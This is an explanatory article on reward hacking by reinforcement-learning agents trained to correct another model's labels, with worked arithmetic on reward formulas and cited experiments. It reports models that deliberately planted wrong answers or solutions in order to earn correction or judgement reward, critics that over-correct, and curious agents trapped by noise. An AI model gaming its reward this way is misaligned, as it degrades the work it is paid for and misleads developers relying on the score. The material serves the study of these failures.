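# Reward hacking when an agent is rewarded for correcting a supervised model's errors

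## How does one model's mistake become another model's reward?

Reward hacking is a failure of machine learning in which a model's training score rises while the work that the score should measure gets worse. It can arise wherever developers train a model on a measurable stand-in for what they want, including in label correction. Companies and researchers use models to label large amounts of data, such as which photographs show a tumour or which answers to a maths problem are right. Some of these labels are wrong, and a second model can learn to find or fix them. If it learns by trial and error, its attempts must be scored, and the score depends directly or indirectly on the first model's errors. That score can rise while the labels stay as bad as they were or get worse.

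### Two ways of training a model

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that come with answers. The training program compares the model's output with the correct answer and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. After enough rounds, the model can label new inputs, though it still makes some errors.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with scores rather than correct answers. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. It chooses actions by a rule called its policy, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines as a mapping from everything the agent has done and observed so far to probabilities for its next action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself and the actions are pieces of text. Developers often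 subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. The penalty is based on KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Large systems combine supervised learning and reinforcement learning. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes how chatbots are usually trained. People rate the chatbot's outputs, a reward model learns by supervised learning to imitate the ratings, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot can therefore collect reward for any output that the reward model wrongly rates as good.

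Leike and colleagues reproduce an extreme example of this from Atari games. The experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. As training went on, the agent's reward from the model rose while its actual game score plummeted.

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when people start using it to control things. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which quotes the remark, separates several mechanisms behind the law. The mildest is imperfect correlation. For example, a basketball team that drafts on height alone gets tall players, some of whom will be bad at basketball. A more severe mechanism appears when optimization reaches cases where the correlation no longer holds at all. This is harder to predict because typical cases don't reveal it. A scorer that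 performs well on ordinary labels may therefore perform badly on the labels that a trained agent seeks out.

The *proxy reward* is the reward the agent trains on, and the *true objective* is what the developers want, which here means correct labels. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) roughly defines reward hacking as what happens when training shifts an agent towards outputs that raise the proxy reward but do worse on the true objective. Theorists have stricter definitions, which matter when working out how accurate a scorer needs to be.

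### The four parts

The *labeller* is the supervised model whose outputs contain the errors. The *corrector* is the agent that learns to find or fix them by reinforcement learning, and a corrector that writes feedback is called a *critic*. The *grader* computes the reward, and can be an answer key, a program, a reward model, a judge model, or the labeller itself. The true label may not be written down. If someone has established it, we call it a *trusted label*, which is correct regardless of the grader's output.

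*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides an example. A language model answers a maths question. A critic reads the question and the answer, judges whether the answer is right, and writes advice. The first model, whose weights stay fixed, then answers again with the advice in view. A checker marks both answers. In the simplest version of the reward, the critic receives 1 if the second answer is correct and 0 if not, minus a KL penalty for drifting from its supervised starting point. No human marks the critique, so apart from the KL penalty, the critic's reward depends only on the first model's second answer.

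### Where the reward comes from

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward-based training for language models, sorts automated feedback into the model's own critiques, trained models, fixed rules, stores of knowledge, and tools such as compilers. For a corrector, it is more useful to sort feedback by how the labeller's error enters the reward calculation.

The grader may compare the corrected label with an answer key, as in Critique-RL, or a program can check the correction. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a critic that advises a second model on how to rewrite code. The rewritten code is then run in a sandbox to see whether it works. Training on automated checks like these is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

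The reward may instead equal the size of the labeller's error. Curiosity-driven agents in video games are a familiar example. A supervised model predicts what the agent will see next, and the agent's reward grows with the prediction error, so the agent learns to seek out situations that the model predicts badly. A corrector rewarded this way would get the most reward by finding the items on which the labeller's error is largest.

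The reward may also depend on a learned model's output. In *Learning to Clean*, Heidari, Zhang and Guo (2025) train an agent to decide which labels in a noisy dataset to change. The reward goes up when an item's label agrees with the labels of its nearest neighbours, and a network trained on the original noisy labels determines which items count as neighbours. The method is attractive because it needs no trusted labels, but that also leaves the reward exposed to the network's mistakes.

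### A thousand labels

Suppose a labeller is right on 800 of 1,000 items, so that the share wrong is p = 0.2. A corrector goes over all of them. Its *fix rate*, a, is the share of wrong labels that it makes right. Its *break rate*, b, is the share of right labels that it makes wrong. It fixes 200a labels and breaks 800b, and in general

change in accuracy = p·a − (1 − p)·b.

If a labeller gets 800 of 1,000 labels right, a corrector with a fix rate of 0.5 and a break rate of 0.05 fixes 100 labels and breaks 40, raising accuracy from 80% to 86%. With a break rate of 0.15, the corrector still fixes 100 labels but breaks 120, and accuracy drops to 78%. When the labeller is 80% accurate, the fix rate has to be more than four times the break rate for the corrector to improve accuracy.

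The more accurate the labeller, the higher a corrector's fix rate must be relative to its break rate to improve the labels overall. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same identity and calculates that the fix rate must be more than 3 times the break rate when the labeller is right 75% of the time, and more than 19 times when it is right 95% of the time. At 95%, a corrector that breaks more than one in 19 right labels makes the labels worse overall, even if it fixes every error.

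In practice, correction can help or hurt. Reitich had one language model solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after seeing another model's worked solutions. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 models revise their own answers with no new information. Both studies prompted models without using reinforcement learning, so they illustrate the balance between errors fixed and errors introduced but provide no evidence about reward hacking.

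| Case | Right before | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solutions (Reitich) | 419 of 500 | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 337 |
| Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solutions (Reitich) | 173 of 500 | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 426 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, revising school maths answers (Zhang) | 230 of 1,319 | 381 of 1,089 | 44 of 230 | 567 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, revising yes/no reading answers (Zhang) | 2,921 of 3,270 | 122 of 349 | 159 of 2,921 | 2,884 |

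In the two rows from Zhang, both models fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model also changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, but it had few right answers to lose, so its score still rose by 25 points. The 70B model changed only about 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its score fell.

Accuracy before and after correction therefore doesn't show how many errors a corrector fixed and how many it introduced. Reitich illustrates this with an older published result in which GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 maths problems and went from 191 correct to 183. GPT-4 could have fixed none of its 9 errors and made 8 correct answers wrong, or fixed all 9 and made 17 correct answers wrong. Distinguishing these cases requires a log of each item, marked by the same standard before and after.

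A corrector does not have to go over everything. Kwon, Park and Kwak (2026), in *REPL*, work out the condition for one that acts only on suspicious labels. Their system labels laser scans of street scenes. A teacher network proposes a label for each small block of space, the system flags the blocks where the teacher and a student network disagree or where either has low confidence, and a refiner network relabels the flagged blocks. Let π be the share of flagged labels that are in fact wrong, and let q and r be the refiner's fix rate and break rate on them. Provided the refiner changes something (q + r > 0), refinement raises accuracy if and only if

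π − r/(q + r) > 0.

Multiplying out gives π·q > (1 − π)·r, which is the earlier identity with π in place of p. In one of their experiments, with 1% of the data labelled by hand, π was 0.917, so the refiner's break rate could be up to about eleven times its fix rate. For the corrector in the running example, which goes over all 1,000 items, π is 0.2, so its break rate must be below a quarter of its fix rate.

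Kwon and colleagues measured how much accurate flagging of errors helps. On a score of overlap with the true labels, their system reached 57.0 without refinement, 60.0 with its own flags, and 67.3 with perfect flags taken from the true labels. The refiner is trained by supervised learning, so it has no reward to hack. But Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the flags can miss errors on which teacher and student are both overconfident. This weakness carries over to correctors that are trained with a reward.

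### Exploiting the formula and exploiting a blind spot

A corrector can raise its reward without improving the labels in two quite different ways.

The agent can exploit the reward formula even when the grader is right about every label. The two correctors above each fixed 100 labels, but one broke 40 and the other broke 120. A reward of one point per fix gives both 100 points, although the second made the data worse overall. Bonuses for successful corrections can create a milder form of this incentive. Rewards for the size of an error have a different problem. When the target is random or ambiguous, some error is irreducible, so no amount of learning stops the reward.

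A corrector can also exploit a *blind spot* in the grader, a kind of input on which a model is consistently wrong and gives no sign of it. Suppose the 1,000 items are photographs, the grader mistakes every husky for a wolf, and the labeller has correctly labelled 40 huskies. If the corrector changes all 40 labels to "wolf", accuracy falls by four points, but the grader counts 40 errors fixed. The reward goes up even if the formula is flawless and makes a full deduction for every correct label the corrector breaks.

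Casper and colleagues describe a physical example in which human raters trained a robotic hand to grasp an object but judged it from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the object and the raters' viewpoint instead of towards the object, because the two looked the same on screen. Replacing human raters with a model does not remove the problem, because, as Wang and colleagues observe, a reward from an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots.

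*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) defines two kinds of grading mistake for the case where software tests supply the reward. A false positive, here called an *accepted error*, is a wrong program that passes the tests, and a false negative, or *rejected correct answer*, is a correct program that fails them. The husky corrector gets its reward from accepted errors. Rejected correct answers can instead keep an agent from learning anything from a task, because all its attempts score zero if the tests reject every reasonable program.

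A bad formula and a blind spot need different repairs. Anyone with trusted labels can detect a bad formula by counting fixes and breaks, then write a better one. A better formula won't fix a blind spot, because the grader lacks the information needed to expose it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a version of this for automated checkers. It shows that the checker's reward can rise while correctness falls, and that even the complete training record is not, in general, enough to identify which rewarded answers were wrong, so that knowledge has to come from outside.

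Researchers know much less about how often correctors do this than about how they could. Few studies look for reward hacking in label-correcting agents, and most of the evidence comes from research on training critics, curiosity rewards, learned judges and imperfect verifiers. In *Features as Rewards*, one of the closest studies to a direct test, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to retract or correct its own false claims. The reward came largely from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. These probes had been trained to imitate a stronger model's verdicts. The researchers considered whether the model would learn to fool the probes, and concluded that in this case the real task was easier for it to learn. They add that more training might change that.

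## Can the agent gain reward without improving the labels when the answer key is right?

If the grader judges every answer accurately, the reward formula is the only thing left for the corrector to exploit. It can do so if the formula rewards fixing an error more than it penalizes creating one. An agent that also writes the first answers can make errors in order to fix them.

### Three rewards for the same critic

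The clearest comparison of formulas comes from Xi and colleagues. Their critic advises a second model on a collection of school maths problems called GSM8K. Both models start from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight language model. The researchers trained the critic with three different rewards, all computed from the same answer key:

- *Final correctness* is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
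- *Change in correctness* is the second answer's mark minus the first answer's mark, so a fix earns 1, a break earns −1, and anything else earns 0.
- The *correction bonus* is 1.0 for a fix, 0.2 for a right answer that stays right, and 0 whenever the second answer is wrong.

The first two rewards made the critic too conservative. The second model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it corrected hardly any more wrong answers. The correction bonus made the critic too aggressive, so the second model corrected more wrong answers but kept changing right ones to wrong ones. Final accuracy was disappointing in all three cases. Xi and colleagues traced this to the critic's judgement. Each reward made the critic better at recognising either right or wrong answers, and worse at recognising the other kind.

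They present these results as training curves and do not report that accuracy fell below its starting point under the bonus. So the experiment demonstrates over-correction, which is weaker than full reward hacking. Some arithmetic shows how the same formula could produce full reward hacking.

### What a fix earns and what a break costs

The labeller in the running example is wrong on a share p = 0.2 of its items. Suppose the corrector has a fix rate of a = 0.5 and a break rate of b = 0.4. If it leaves every answer alone, accuracy stays at 0.80. If it reworks every answer, it fixes 10% of all items and breaks 32%, so accuracy falls to 0.58.

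Under the correction bonus, an agent that leaves every label alone earns an average of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 per item. An agent that reworks every label earns 1.0 on the 10% of items it fixes and 0.2 on the 48% that were right and stay right, for an average of 0.196. Reworking every label therefore raises the reward by more than a fifth while lowering accuracy by 22 points, even though every item is graded correctly.

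The cause is a mismatch between two prices. Let G be what the corrector gains by fixing a wrong answer instead of leaving it wrong, and let L be what it loses by breaking a right answer instead of keeping it. Reworking raises the mean reward when

p·a·G > (1 − p)·b·L.

Reworking raises accuracy when the same inequality holds with G and L equal, but the correction bonus sets G to 1.0 and L to 0.2. With p = 0.2 and a = 0.5, reworking lowers accuracy once the break rate exceeds 12.5%, but it still raises the expected reward until the break rate reaches 62.5%.

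A real critic would not treat all items alike. If it can estimate the chance w that a particular answer is wrong, the inequality applies to each item with w in place of p. At the fix and break rates above, reworking an answer improves expected accuracy only if w is above 44%, but with the bonus it raises expected reward whenever w is above 14%. The bonus therefore does harm when the critic is unsure, with w between 14% and 44%. A critic that could always tell right from wrong would have no such conflict, because w would always be 0 or 1 and both thresholds would lead to the same action.

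This reasoning doesn't explain the over-cautious critics. Final correctness and change in correctness both set G and L at 1, so both rank the two options correctly. They are almost the same reward. The critic cannot change the first answer, so subtracting that answer's score shifts the reward for every possible critique by the same amount. Xi and colleagues suggest that such rewards do too little to train the critic's judgement because the critic is rewarded only through the second model's answer. A critic that under-corrects misses chances to improve the labels but doesn't make them worse.

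### Training the critic's judgement first

Their remedy has two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 when its verdict on the first answer matches the answer key and 0 when it does not, and the second answer plays no part. In the second stage the critic earns the final-correctness reward plus a weighted share of the verdict reward, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the critic from the first stage. (The paper gives the weight as 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix.)

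On GSM8K, the second model got 66.0% of answers right with no critic. Accuracy rose to 69.1% with a critic trained only by supervised learning, to 70.6% with one trained with the reward from *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, which depends only on the revised answer, and to 75.9% with the two-stage critic. The two-stage critic's verdicts were right 87.4% of the time, compared with about 77% for the other two. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the supervised critic lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 46.5%, while the two-stage critic raised it to 56.7%.

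Xi and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the full method reached 48.6% final accuracy. Removing the verdict reward and the KL anchor from the second stage lowered this to 47.3%, and the share of correct verdicts fell from 82.8% to 77.7%. Keeping both but replacing the reward for final correctness with the correction bonus gave 47.7% accuracy. So the bonus that had produced an aggressive critic did little harm to a critic that already judged well, as the item-by-item calculation suggests. On AQuA, where verdicts were less reliable, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 2.0 points instead of 0.9. This also fits the calculation, but two test sets are too few to confirm the pattern.

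### Charging for broken answers

The other obvious repair is to increase the penalty for changing a correct label to a wrong one. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model that revises its own answers to science questions, so the same model is both labeller and corrector. The model answers, receives a short message from a simulated user, and answers again. The message may be hostile, neutral or supportive, and it contains no information about the right answer, so the model cannot use its tone as a cue.

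The agent earns 1.0 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −1.0 for breaking a right one, and −0.1 when a wrong answer stays wrong. In the running example, leaving everything alone earns 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.46. Reworking everything earns 0.10 + 0.288 − 0.32 − 0.01 = 0.058, so the reward now falls along with accuracy.

| Reward | Leave every answer | Rework every answer | Gain from a fix (G) | Loss from a break (L) |
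|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final correctness | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Change in correctness | 0 | −0.22 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correction bonus | 0.16 | 0.196 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| ReCrit's four weights | 0.46 | 0.058 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

ReCrit's weights discourage some rework that would improve accuracy. With p = 0.2 and a = 0.5, reworking everything at a break rate of 10% would still improve accuracy, but it would lower the reward, which rises only when the break rate is below 8.6%. For a labeller that is usually right, this seems better than rewarding rework that lowers accuracy.

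In tests on chemistry, biomedicine and earth science, the method raised average accuracy after the user's message from 38.2% to 51.5% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 45.4% to 55.6% for one with 9 billion. But both models also abandoned right answers on more questions in all three tests. On the chemistry test, the smaller model abandoned a right answer on 6.0% of questions, up from 1.5%, and corrected a wrong answer on 16.5%, up from 1.0%.

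An experiment that adds the parts of the method one at a time shows where those extra breaks come from. The figures below are averages over the three tests for the larger model.

| Version | Fixed (% of questions) | Broken (% of questions) | Right after feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.78 | 2.68 | 45.40 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.89 | 3.72 | 45.03 |
| Reward for the change between answers | 7.54 | 3.33 | 50.12 |
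| With the calibrated four weights | 7.27 | 2.17 | 51.24 |
| With training focused on the second answer | 8.11 | 1.68 | 53.00 |
| With a separate model choosing the final answer | 13.54 | 4.58 | 55.59 |

Breaks fell from 3.72% to 1.68% as the researchers refined the reward, as expected from its weights. They rose again only with the last addition, a separately trained model that reads the candidate answers and picks one. That model added 2.6 points of accuracy, so the headline results combine its effect with the reward's.

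The reward in the second row, which is for the final answer, ranks policies correctly, but training on it achieved almost nothing. Xu and colleagues sample several attempts at each question and score each attempt relative to the others. A reward of 0 or 1 for the final answer is often the same for every attempt, which leaves nothing to learn from. The four weights spread the scores out because they give different rewards for a fix and a kept answer.

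The arithmetic does not always predict the result of training. When Xu and colleagues raised the penalty for staying wrong from 0 to 0.1, fixes increased from 3.48% to 5.09%, but at 0.4 fixes dropped sharply and breaks increased. Even at 0.4, a break loses more reward than a fix gains (1.6 against 1.4), so the inequality does not predict this. Xu and colleagues suggest that a heavy penalty on persistent errors teaches the model to switch answers whenever a user pushes back.

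### When the agent also writes the first answer

So far the corrector has had to take the first answer as given. In self-correction, one model writes both answers, and the training can reward it for both. Let r1 and r2 be the marks for the first and second answers, each 1 or 0, and add a bonus for improvement with strength α. The whole episode then earns

r1 + r2 + α(r2 − r1).

An agent that is right both times earns a reward of 2, while one that fails and then fixes its answer earns 1 + α. If α is above 1, the agent earns more by failing deliberately and then fixing its answer. If an unfixed error earns nothing, planting errors has the higher expected reward whenever the fix succeeds with a probability above 2/(1 + α), which is only 18% at α = 10.

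*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of bonus with α = 10, and its models did not learn to give a wrong first answer in order to correct it. Its method, SCoRe, trains a language model to improve its own answers without outside feedback. SCoRe applies the bonus only to the second answer. The training update for the first answer uses r1 alone, so the model gains nothing from getting that answer wrong. Because r1 is already fixed when the model gives its second answer, the bonus only multiplies the reward for getting the second answer right by 1 + α.

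SCoRe also has a preparatory stage that rewards the model only for its second answer, while a strong KL penalty keeps its first answers close to those it gave before training. This teaches the model to treat the two answers separately before a second stage trains both. The results below are for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 MATH problems. A dash marks a figure the paper does not give.

| Version | First answer right (%) | Second answer right (%) | Fixed (% of problems) | Broken (% of problems) |
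|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Supervised training on repaired answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| SCoRe without the improvement bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | – | – |
| SCoRe without the preparatory stage | 59.2 | 61.4 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers only | 61.8 | 59.4 | – | – |

SCoRe training raised the accuracy of the model's first answers by 7.4 points, whereas planting errors to correct later would have lowered it. Most of the gain in self-correction came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. When asked to look again, the model spoiled 30% of its right answers before training and about 2% after. The share of wrong answers it fixed rose less, from about 10% to 14.5%.

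ReCrit is vulnerable in the same way. It gives a weight of 1.0 to a wrong answer followed by a right one and 0.6 to two right answers, so the model would gain by answering wrongly first if the credit reached the first answer. Xu and colleagues direct most of the credit to the second answer. In their tests, first-answer accuracy held steady or rose for the larger model and fell by 0.4 to 3.0 points for the smaller one. The largest drop amounts to six questions out of 200, which is weak evidence of a real decline.

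Kumar and colleagues had more trouble with the opposite failure, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then repeat it. When they applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, repeating a good first answer gets as much reward as real self-correction and is easier to learn. As long as the first answers are good, nobody would call this reward hacking, but a corrector that only repeats the answer it starts with will be no use on errors it hasn't seen before.

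In a further test with α = 1, they let credit from the second answer flow back to the first, discounted by a factor γ of 0.8. The model again stopped correcting, but they do not report that it failed on purpose, which is consistent with the incentives. The first answer earns 1 + γ if both answers are right, and γ(1 + α) if it is wrong and the second answer fixes it. Deliberate errors therefore increase the reward only when α exceeds 1/γ, which is 1.25 here. The α of 10 that they used elsewhere would have been far above this threshold.

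### When is paying for improvement harmless?

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell answered a general version of this question in 1999 with potential-based reward shaping. The method assigns every state of the task a number, its potential Φ. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is again the discount on later rewards. Adding this bonus never changes which policy is best.

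The proof is short when γ = 1. The agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving, so the total bonus over an episode is the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If the last state always has a potential of zero and the agent does not choose where it starts, every policy collects the same total bonus. An agent can't gain by going backwards and then forwards again, because the step back loses as much bonus as the step forward earns.

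A bonus of α(r2 − r1) looks like a difference of potentials, with Φ equal to α times the mark of the current answer. Whether it changes the best policy depends on where the episode begins. When a corrector works on a fixed labeller's output, the first answer exists before the episode starts, so the corrector cannot influence the −αr1 term. The theorem would require the αr2 term to be constant, which it is not, but that term rewards a correct final label, which is already the true objective, so the best policy stays the same.

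When the agent writes the first answer, the episode starts from a blank page, so proper shaping would also add a bonus of αr1 for the step from the blank page to the first answer. The formula r1 + r2 + α(r2 − r1) omits that bonus, so it subtracts αr1 after a right first answer without ever having added it. With the bonus restored, failing and then fixing the answer still earns 1 + α, but being right twice earns 2 + α, so the agent no longer has a reason to plant errors. SCoRe achieves a similar result by not applying the bonus to the first answer.

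Xi and colleagues' correction bonus is not a difference of potentials, and a corrector that passed over the same labels more than once could gain reward by breaking right labels and then restoring them, even with a fixed labeller and a perfect answer key. Keeping a right label through two rounds earns 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, while breaking it in the first round and restoring it in the second earns 0 + 1.0 = 1.0. Rewarding the change in correctness avoids this, because breaking a label loses exactly as much reward as fixing it gains. ReCrit's weights avoid it too, since they give 1.2 for keeping the label twice and a total of zero for breaking and restoring it.

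### Planted errors in practice

At least two published training runs appear to have produced planted errors. In the first, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, trained models with about a billion parameters to write short Python programs and then revise them. Software tests marked both versions. The reward for the whole episode was

(r2 − r1) + γ·r1,

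where γ sets how much the first program counts. With γ = 0 the reward is pure improvement, and the researchers report that training often raised it by deliberately lowering r1. With γ = 1 only the second program counts, and the model failed to learn self-correction, much as Kumar and colleagues had found.

Cho and colleagues settled on γ = 0.5, which worked. On a standard set of programming tasks, one model's first programs were right 45.0% of the time and its second programs 54.2%. In principle, though, the formula still favours planted errors. If each program scores either 0 or 1, two right programs earn 0.5 and a failure followed by a fix earns 1. The trained model had little to gain from planting errors because it was poor at repairs. It fixed about 20% of its wrong programs and kept about 96% of its right ones, so a wrong first program earned about 0.20 on average and a right one about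 0.46. A model that could repair its planted errors half the time would earn more by planting them, so this reward could stop being safe as the agent improves.

They could not use SCoRe's safeguard unchanged. When they kept a small model's first answers close to the original model's, training collapsed and the reward fell to zero. Small models tend to write nearly the same program twice, so a penalty that keeps the first answer from changing also keeps the second from changing.

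In the second run, the agent flags errors but doesn't have to fix them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, had a model solve maths problems and then judge its own solutions. In one version of the experiment, only the judgements earned reward. The researchers report that the model deliberately wrote wrong solutions, which is easy, and then correctly labelled them all as wrong, so it earned the reward for accurate judgement without having learned to judge.

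The word "deliberately" may be too strong. The solutions earned no reward, so any pressure on them must have come through the weights that solving and judging share. If the solutions had got worse for some other reason, "wrong" would still have become the safe verdict, and the outcome would have looked much the same. In either case, performance was much better when Yang and colleagues had the model judge a fixed set of solutions prepared in advance, which kept it from influencing the errors. Rewarding correct solutions also worked. A corrector cannot gain reward this way if it shares no weights with its labeller and has no influence on the labeller's training.

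Credit for the whole episode can reinforce wrong answers even without an improvement bonus. *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) studies models that get several attempts at a problem and are told after each one whether it was right. If the reward is 1 for success on any attempt, a model that fails and then succeeds gets positive credit for the failed attempt too. Succeeding on the first attempt earns the same reward as succeeding later, so the model has no reason to fail first or to avoid doing so.

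They compared this with two ways of crediting each attempt separately. Giving every attempt its own pass or fail mark led to the fewest attempts on maths and maze problems, because it concentrates training on the first. The alternative multiplies each attempt's credit by the estimated chance that all later attempts will fail. If a second attempt would succeed 80% of the time, success on the first gets a weight of only 0.2. This version solved the most problems overall. But on an artificial puzzle with a very strict checker, plain pass or fail marks did worse than whole-episode credit, which the researchers attribute to failed attempts sometimes being useful to the next one. For label correction, the choice depends on whether anyone will use the labeller by itself, since weak first attempts are acceptable only when people will use just the final labels.

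### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Rewarding the critic's verdicts, as Xi and colleagues do in their first stage, closes one loophole but opens a smaller one. The critic can often guess the verdict because there are only two options. If the labeller is right 80% of the time, a critic that approves everything earns a mean verdict reward of 0.8 without finding any errors.

Yang and colleagues had the opposite problem. Early in training, only about 10% of their model's solutions were right, so the reward pushed the critic towards calling everything wrong. They therefore kept only one right and one wrong solution for each question, which raised the average accuracy of verdicts across five sets of maths problems from 74.9% to 78.6%. Giving larger rewards for verdicts on the rarer kind of solution instead raised it to 77.4%.

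When correct and incorrect solutions are balanced, blind guessing earns less reward than real judgement, but a guess is still right half the time. A critic may point to an error that isn't there, miss the one that is, and still conclude correctly that the solution is wrong. Checking against the answer key can't separate this critique from a sound one, because the key contains only final answers. This happens less when the task is to solve a maths problem, since faulty working rarely ends at the right number. When a corrector gives the right verdict with a wrong explanation, whoever makes the repair will look in the wrong place.

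Their partial solution is to test whether the critique helps. The model revises its solution n times using the critique, and k of the revisions are correct. The critic earns 0.7 for a correct verdict, plus 0.7·k/n if it called the solution wrong or 0.1·k/n if it called the solution right. A critique that finds the real error should lead to more correct revisions. This "denoised" reward improved both the solutions and the verdicts, even with only one revision per critique to save computation.

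The formula itself favours false alarms over missed errors. If the critic marks a correct solution as wrong and the revision is still correct, it loses the 0.7 for the verdict but earns 0.7 for the revision. Approving the solution would have earned 0.8, so a false alarm can lower the reward by as little as 0.1, whereas approving a wrong solution lowers it by at least 0.7. This pushes the critic to raise an alarm when it is unsure, even though verdicts became more accurate overall in these experiments.

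A successful repair also doesn't prove that the critique's reasoning was sound. Xi and colleagues took 600 critiques that had led the second model from a wrong answer to a right one, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, check them against reference solutions. GPT-4o judged the critique's verdict correct in 96.2% of cases and rated 93.3% of the critiques as high quality. In the remaining few per cent, the second model reached the right answer despite a faulty critique, and the critic got full reward for final correctness. The sample leaves out every critique that failed to produce a fix, so the overall share of poor critiques is probably higher.

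## What does an agent learn when its reward is the size of the model's error?

Rewarding an agent for its corrections requires someone to check them. A scheme that takes less work adapts the curiosity reward used in video games. The agent's reward is the difference between the supervised model's prediction and a new annotation, and the model then trains on the items the agent picked. The scheme works as long as the model can learn from its mistakes.

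### Curiosity

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this kind of reward in 1991 for agents that explore with no outside goal. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write it as

r = ‖predicted next observation − actual next observation‖.

The predictive model trains on what the agent finds. As the model's error falls, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) made the idea work on images by measuring the error on a compressed description of each frame instead of on its pixels. The agent in that paper got through much of the first level of Super Mario Bros. without any reward from the game.

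Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried the method in 54 environments. Curious agents using the same kind of description as Pathak and colleagues outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, though they were never trained on the score. In Breakout, for example, losing the last life resets the bricks to a pattern the model already predicts well, so the agent earns more reward by keeping the ball in play. Games like this are nearly deterministic, so a good enough model could learn to predict almost everything in them.

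### What remains after training

Labels are often less predictable than Breakout. Let y be the label that comes back for an item, m the average of the labels that annotators would give it, and f the labeller's prediction. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, start from a standard identity that splits the expected squared error into three parts:

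E[(y − f)²] = E[(y − m)²] + (E[f] − m)² + E[(f − E[f])²].

The model's expected squared error on an item is the sum of variance, squared bias and noise. Variance is how much the prediction would change if the model had trained on a different sample of data, and it shrinks with more data. Bias is the gap between the model's typical prediction and the average label, and a flexible enough model can close it. Noise, or irreducible error, is the spread of the labels around their own average, which doesn't depend on the model. As a flexible model trains on more data, the reward for each item therefore falls towards that item's noise, and the agent eventually earns most by choosing the noisiest items. If a share d of annotators answer yes to a yes/no question, the noise is d(1 − d), which is largest when they split evenly.

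Suppose a labeller handles two classes of photograph, and the agent's reward is the labeller's error rate on whichever class the agent picks. On road signs the error starts at 0.40, and training can bring it down to 0.05. On facial expressions it stays at 0.30, because each label comes from one annotator and three in ten annotators disagree with the majority. The agent starts with the signs because their error is higher. Once that error drops below 0.30, the agent switches to facial expressions and stays there, because the reward never falls. By then, training has cut the error on signs by 0.10 out of a possible 0.35, so 71% of the improvement is never made. This is milder than reward hacking in the strict sense, since the labels stop improving but don't get worse.

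### The noisy television

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a screen of white noise and never leaves it. Burda and colleagues did not see the effect in their games, so they built an environment to produce it. The agent had to cross a nine-room maze and received a reward of 1 only when it reached the goal in the farthest room. Agents with only this reward never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

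Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently with enough training. A reward for reaching the goal can thus draw an agent away from noise, but the agent in the photograph example has no such reward.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a trap of this kind in an ordinary Atari game, Bank Heist, in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and returns. A curious agent learned to drive in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite, because the model could predict neither the banks' locations nor the explosions. The agent explored less of the maze, but its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. The score was therefore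 a misleading measure of its exploration.

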